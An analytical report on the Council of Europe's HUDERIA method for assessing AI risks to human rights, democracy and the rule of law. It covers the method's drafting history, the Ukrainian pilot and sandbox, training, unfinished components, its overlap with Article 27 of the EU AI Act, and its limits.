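The Council of Europe dropped the assurance case first. Its *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology*, which the CAI's Secretariat wrote in May 2022, includes a risk analysis, stakeholder engagement, an impact assessment, a mitigation plan and repeated review, but no assurance case. The Secretariat expected to base the method "to a large extent" on earlier work, including the Turing Institute's proposal, and gave no reason for the omission. It set two general aims, to respect the discretion of national authorities and to fit in with companies' existing compliance practices. Either might explain the omission, because an assurance case would have been a large new documentation task.

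The fixed formula disappeared early as well. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, published a confidential draft by the Secretariat. The draft is undated but probably from 2022, because the Secretariat still planned to attach the method to the treaty. It lists scale, scope and likelihood as parts of a "risk calibration mechanism" but leaves the states that join the treaty to decide how to combine them. It mentions the need to establish a legal basis only as one risk factor in a long list, with no instruction to stop.

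The records do suggest a reason in the case of the formula. In the Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022), the chair of the CAI explained that the method was "not prescribing a particular concrete model", so that each state could set up its own. The chair also proposed separating the method from the treaty. An early draft of the treaty would have required states to adopt a risk assessment methodology and included HUDERIA as an appendix.

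The committee agreed to the separation in January 2023. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting Report* (2023), Leslie helped present the draft Methodology at that meeting. Leslie and the Secretariat described it as a set of essential elements, to which the committee could later add a concrete model for states to use voluntarily. So the lead author of the 2021 proposal took part in the move to a looser text, though the report does not record what Leslie thought of removing the scores.

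The CAI returned to the subject in September 2024, when it had finished the treaty and had a new draft of the Methodology. The Council of Europe's *11th Plenary Meeting Report* (2024) lists many complaints from CAI members. They wanted the core text to be easier to use and no longer than 25 pages, with the details in appendices. HUDERAF was more than 300 pages long. Members also asked for a better explanation of how to calibrate risk, and for ways to reconcile COBRA with an approach based on thresholds.

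Two months later, the committee adopted a text that permits thresholds, scenarios and several other approaches. This settled the disagreement about method without explaining how to calibrate risk.

The zero questions also go back to the September meeting, where members wanted project teams to address the "zero" question of whether, given the assessment's findings, they should proceed at all. By November, this had become the six zero questions in triage. The meeting report contains no discussion of the old "STOP" message, so it does not show whether members saw the zero questions as replacing it.

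The Council of Europe added probability to the mitigation stage late in the drafting. In slides from the summer of 2024, Pak still described that stage as an assessment of severity alone, and the early risk estimate still left out reversibility. By the end of November, the mitigation stage also covered probability, and the early estimate included reversibility. The meeting reports give no reason for adding probability, and the Council of Europe's *12th Plenary Meeting Report* (2024) records that the committee adopted the Methodology but does not explain either revision. The Secretariat may have wanted to match Article 16 of the treaty, which refers to both the severity and the probability of impacts, but this is a guess.

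### The missing COBRA Resource D

The COBRA resources are labelled A, B, C, E and F, with no D. When the CAI adopted the Methodology in November 2024, the Council of Europe had already listed the same five letters in the footnotes as material to complete in 2025.

The later records do not clear this up. According to the Council of Europe's *13th Plenary Meeting Report* (2025), the committee discussed Resource E and then Resources A to C in May 2025. The Council of Europe's *14th Plenary Meeting Report* (2025) covers the adoption of all five that November. Neither report mentions Resource D. The only explanation is a footnote in the consolidated edition of April 2026, where the Council of Europe notes that the CAI considered including a Resource D and that a future committee could still add one. The footnote does not describe what Resource D would have contained or explain why it was left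 out.

Resource D would have come between the lists of risk factors and the areas of concern, so it might have explained how to turn risk factors into a level of risk. That would fit the committee's difficulties with calibration, but no published record confirms it. The CDNET discussed five further components of the Model in April 2026, and the Council of Europe's list of them included neither Resource D nor an assurance case.

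## Has HUDERIA been used, and what are its limits?

Companies in Ukraine have tried HUDERIA on real products, and the Council of Europe has trained officials from many countries to use it. However, no completed assessment from the Ukrainian pilot appears to be public, and most evidence about how well the method works comes from people who helped design or run it.

### The Ukrainian pilot

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation led the pilot in 2024 and 2025. It began with a national webinar in September 2024. The organisers then paired each company with a mentor who focused on the legal side and helped it complete the process. At the companies' request, the organisers also gave an introductory presentation on human rights.

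The fullest account comes from two people with a stake in the project. Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*, describe the pilot as a success. Leslie led the Turing Institute's 2021 proposal, and Klymchuk advises Ukraine's deputy minister on EU integration and international AI policy. They list these products:

- a platform that analyses video
- assistive technologies for people managing autism or recovering from trauma
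- a career planning tool
- a fitness app that uses computer vision
- a tool that fills in doctors' reports automatically
- a platform for analysing open-source intelligence, meaning information from publicly available sources.

These systems cover a useful range of risks for a test. An error in a doctor's report could affect a patient's treatment, and video analysis can be used for surveillance, whereas the fitness app might need little more than a first check.

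But Leslie and Klymchuk do not name the companies or report what any of the assessments found. They write that the mentors' support turned abstract criteria into "workflow, documentation, and design decisions", but they give no example of such a decision, so a reader cannot tell whether the video company dropped a risky feature or only wrote a document about it. The teams recorded their decisions in project summary reports, which would be much better evidence if the ministry published them.

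The companies also started before the guidance was finished. In slides from July 2024, the Council of Europe (2024) described a piloting programme as part of its continuing work on the method. The Ukrainian webinar took place two months before the CAI adopted the Methodology and more than a year before it adopted the COBRA resources. The pilot is therefore better evidence about the general approach than about the specific questions a team would answer today.

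Participants asked for a way to check compliance with the EU's AI Act alongside HUDERIA, for basic human rights training, and for more concrete examples to help them judge how severe a harm would be for different groups. The COBRA resources now include many examples, but the Council still sets no thresholds for severity, which is a real weakness.

Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that, with enough support, this kind of assessment becomes a "catalyst for better products". Their evidence is too thin to show this, because they do not compare any product before and after its assessment, or compare the participants with similar companies that did not take part. The pilot does suggest that start-ups can work through the method with a mentor's help, and that they notice when the guidance is too vague.

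### HUDERIA in the national sandbox

In August 2025, the ministry added HUDERIA to the "menu" of expert support in its AI sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test new products. The word "menu" suggests that HUDERIA is optional for companies. According to Leslie and Klymchuk, the ministry also wants to use the sandbox to test AI products for government.

Olha Osinska, who heads the sandbox, presented the pilot to the CAI in November 2025. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, Italy's delegation asked what public authorities gain from the sandbox, and Ukraine's replied that regulators learn which problems companies run into and can use this when they make policy. Experts from the relevant ministries, including health and education, work directly with the companies. This could improve the assessments, because a health official might spot a danger in the doctors'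 tool that its developers had missed. But the meeting report contains no findings from any assessment.

The Council now leads a follow-on project with the Ukrainian ministry and Moldova's Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalization. The Council's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* calls the project the "first large-scale national application of HUDERIA". The project is to produce simpler assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help evaluate systems. The prototype could save small companies a lot of time, but it could also make it easy to generate a plausible list of harms without speaking to anyone the system affects.

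### Is there an independent evaluation?

The Council of Europe's Directorate of Internal Oversight is evaluating the organisation's work on AI, including HUDERIA, the treaty, other standards and training, according to the Council's list of current evaluations. The directorate has not yet reported its findings. The evaluation is not fully external, because the directorate is part of the Council. It is meant to advise the Council on how to position its future AI work, and may provide little evidence about whether particular assessments prevented harm.

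There are also signs of use outside Ukraine. The Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), the official French report of the CDNET's first meeting, covers the admission of 34 organisations as observers, several of which said they use HUDERIA, implement it or draw inspiration from it. The report does not identify these organisations or specify which of the three each one does, and an organisation can draw inspiration from HUDERIA without completing an assessment.

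### Training and expert meetings

The Council's main training programme is the HUDERIA Academy. The first took place in Strasbourg from 16 to 18 June 2025, with about 90 participants from justice ministries, data protection authorities, ombudsperson institutions, security services, national parliaments and other bodies. Some delegations were learning about the method for the first time.

Later courses focused on particular fields. A workshop in Bucharest in September 2025 used a case study on cybercrime. The Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held an academy on health for 30 participants in Paris in September 2026. Local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended another academy in Paris that November. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities*, the academy's aims included testing the method on one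 high-priority local use of AI and learning how to adapt it for local government.

These numbers don't show how many systems anyone has assessed. Trainees work on a prepared case for a few days, with an instructor nearby and no launch date to meet. Back at work, an official has to get information from a supplier, find time to consult people, and perhaps tell a senior colleague that a popular project should stop. The courses may well make this easier, but finding out would require following up with former participants.

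The HUDERIA Platform brings together technical experts and practitioners to tell the Council of Europe how practical the method is. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025) announced a first meeting of 20 to 25 experts for 19 and 20 June 2025. A second followed on 12 and 13 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) lists workflows, documentation, complaint procedures and the needs of private companies among the topics.

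The second meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. That probably encouraged frank criticism, but the Council's public summary lists the topics but not the criticisms. RegHorizon, a consultancy whose managing partner attended the meeting in Strasbourg, gives three priorities in a short note, *The Council of Europe Expert Group*: simpler tools that work in real settings, a vocabulary that different sectors share, and better coordination and training. The note also gets COBRA's full name wrong, which is some evidence that a shared vocabulary is needed.

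### Which parts are still unfinished?

The CDNET had until 31 December 2026 to complete the guidance on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities. It adopted both in October 2026, about two months early. Three further components of the Model remain, along with two related projects. In the committee's terms of reference, the Council of Europe gives these deadlines:

| Work | Deadline |
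|---|---|
| Online collection of examples of HUDERIA in use | 30 June 2027 |
| Guidelines on public procurement | 31 December 2027 |
| Report on interoperability clauses | 31 December 2027 |
| Templates and workflow for documentation | 31 December 2027 |
| Analysis of what different groups of users need | 31 December 2027 |

The committee will next meet in plenary from 6 to 8 April 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*.

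The procurement guidelines are important for public bodies, which often buy AI systems instead of building them. The employment agency from the earlier example might need a contract that requires its supplier to disclose what data the classifier was trained on. Without one, the agency could struggle to answer some of COBRA's most basic questions.

The online collection could fill the biggest gap in the evidence, depending on which cases it includes. The terms of reference give "successful use cases" as an example of what to collect. Successful cases alone would help new users, but they could not show how often teams give up halfway, miss a serious harm or ignore their own findings.

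### HUDERIA and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will soon require some organisations that use AI systems, which it calls deployers, to carry out a similar assessment. They must complete this fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty applies to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

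The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has reportedly postponed it to 2 December 2027.

A public employment agency in the EU that used software to filter job applications would have to comply with Article 27, because the Act lists such software as high-risk. Article 27 would not normally apply to a commercial recruiter using the same software to fill private jobs, although other parts of the Act would.

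| | HUDERIA | Article 27 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | Any organisation that chooses to | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates if the details change |
| What it covers | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Fundamental rights |
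| Consulting affected people | Recommended in some cases | Encouraged but not required |
| Reporting to an authority | Not required | Deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results |

A HUDERIA assessment could supply much of the content that Article 27 requires, but would not satisfy the duty by itself. The Act requires a description of how the deployer will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups it may affect, the specific harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur. The agency could reuse its list of harms and its mitigation plan, though it would have no such plan if it had stopped after COBRA. It would still have to add anything missing, fill in the template that the EU's AI Office must develop under the Act, and notify the authority.

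The Ukrainian companies had this kind of overlap in mind when they asked for help with the AI Act. The CDNET's report on interoperability might help, but in April 2026 the committee was still discussing what the term should mean for HUDERIA. The report is also due four weeks after the EU duty reportedly starts, so deployers who want to use both methods may have to work out the overlap themselves.

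### Voluntary use and self-assessment

Organisations can choose not to use HUDERIA unless a law or contract requires it. The first volunteers are likely to be those that already take human rights seriously, while a company that expects an unwelcome result can skip the assessment.

The best argument for keeping HUDERIA voluntary is that it can spread further, because countries with very different legal systems can adapt it without first agreeing on common duties. At the CDNET's April 2026 meeting, representatives of South Korea and Egypt, neither of which belongs to the Council of Europe, stressed the importance of aligning national approaches with international models such as HUDERIA. A binding method would probably have interested them less. This is a good reason for the Council to keep the text flexible, but it does little to help a job applicant whose local agency has never read HUDERIA.

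Self-assessment is a problem even among willing users, because the team that wants to launch a system may also decide whether its harms are serious enough to need more work. HUDERIA offers some protection by encouraging teams to examine their own blind spots, bring in outside experts and talk to the people affected, but a team can skip all of these steps. The Ukrainian mentors gave companies an outside view, though their role was to help complete the process, not to audit the answers.

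The Council's own Congress of Local and Regional Authorities went further in April 2026, recommending that governments create national arrangements, such as a supervisory body, for "continuous auditing and review" of the AI systems that towns and regions use. The recommendation did not criticize HUDERIA. In its reply, the Council of Europe's CDNET said that HUDERIA's tools could help with the "iterative review and assessment" of such systems, but did not mention auditing. A team that reviews its own work every year may correct many mistakes, but its review is not independent.

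### Publication

HUDERIA users do not have to publish their assessments, though the Council suggests publishing some of the findings where appropriate. But under the EU's rules, most public authorities will have to enter a summary of their Article 27 findings in an EU database.

Confidentiality may make a start-up more honest about a security weakness, since competitors and potential attackers will never read the answer. But this only justifies withholding the sensitive details. The agency could publish the harms it found, the groups at risk and the measures it took without explaining how to break into its database. Because the Ukrainian pilot's assessments were kept private, developers of products similar to the six kinds assessed can learn almost nothing from the results.

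### The cost to small teams

A full HUDERIA assessment is a lot of work for a small organisation. COBRA alone involves dozens of questions, and the later elements may require consultations and specialist advice. Each company in the Ukrainian pilot had a mentor, and providing one for every start-up or town council in Europe would be expensive. The Congress has noted that many local officials lack the capacity and resources to make the best use of AI, let alone assess it.

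The Council responds that users can adapt the work to the risk. A charity with a simple tool for booking meeting rooms could finish after a short COBRA analysis. This flexibility helps least when a small team builds a product that could do serious harm, such as the assistive technologies for trauma recovery in the Ukrainian pilot.

In April 2026, CDNET members stressed that HUDERIA must be practical for small and medium-sized businesses, and the committee welcomed plans for an interactive online tool. The Congress wants smaller municipalities to cooperate on AI through consortia, and towns that buy the same system could share the work by dividing up the technical questions. Each town would still need to consider how the system affects its own residents, since a chatbot that works well in one town may fail in another where many people speak a minority language.

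### General-purpose models

HUDERIA works best when a team knows what a system is for. Much of COBRA depends on the setting in which the system is used, and the developer of a large language model cannot know most of those settings in advance, because the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. The developer could assess the uses it expects, but its customers will find others.

COBRA's Resource B has entries on large language models (B.6.2) and repurposing (B.6.7), and the Council expects teams to reassess a system when its purpose changes. An organisation that uses a model for a particular purpose can also carry out its own assessment. If the employment agency replaced its classifier with a general-purpose model, it could still study how the new rankings affected applicants with career gaps.

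Neither the developer nor the agency has all the information. The developer knows how it trained the model but not who will apply for the agency's jobs. The agency may learn nothing about the training data, and the developer could change the model without much warning. The new component on roles and responsibilities is meant to help organisations divide such work, and the procurement guidelines could help buyers ask for what they need. But neither can oblige a developer to answer, and a small agency has little bargaining power over a large AI company. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by giving developers of general-purpose models separate duties, including providing information to companies that build the models into their own systems.
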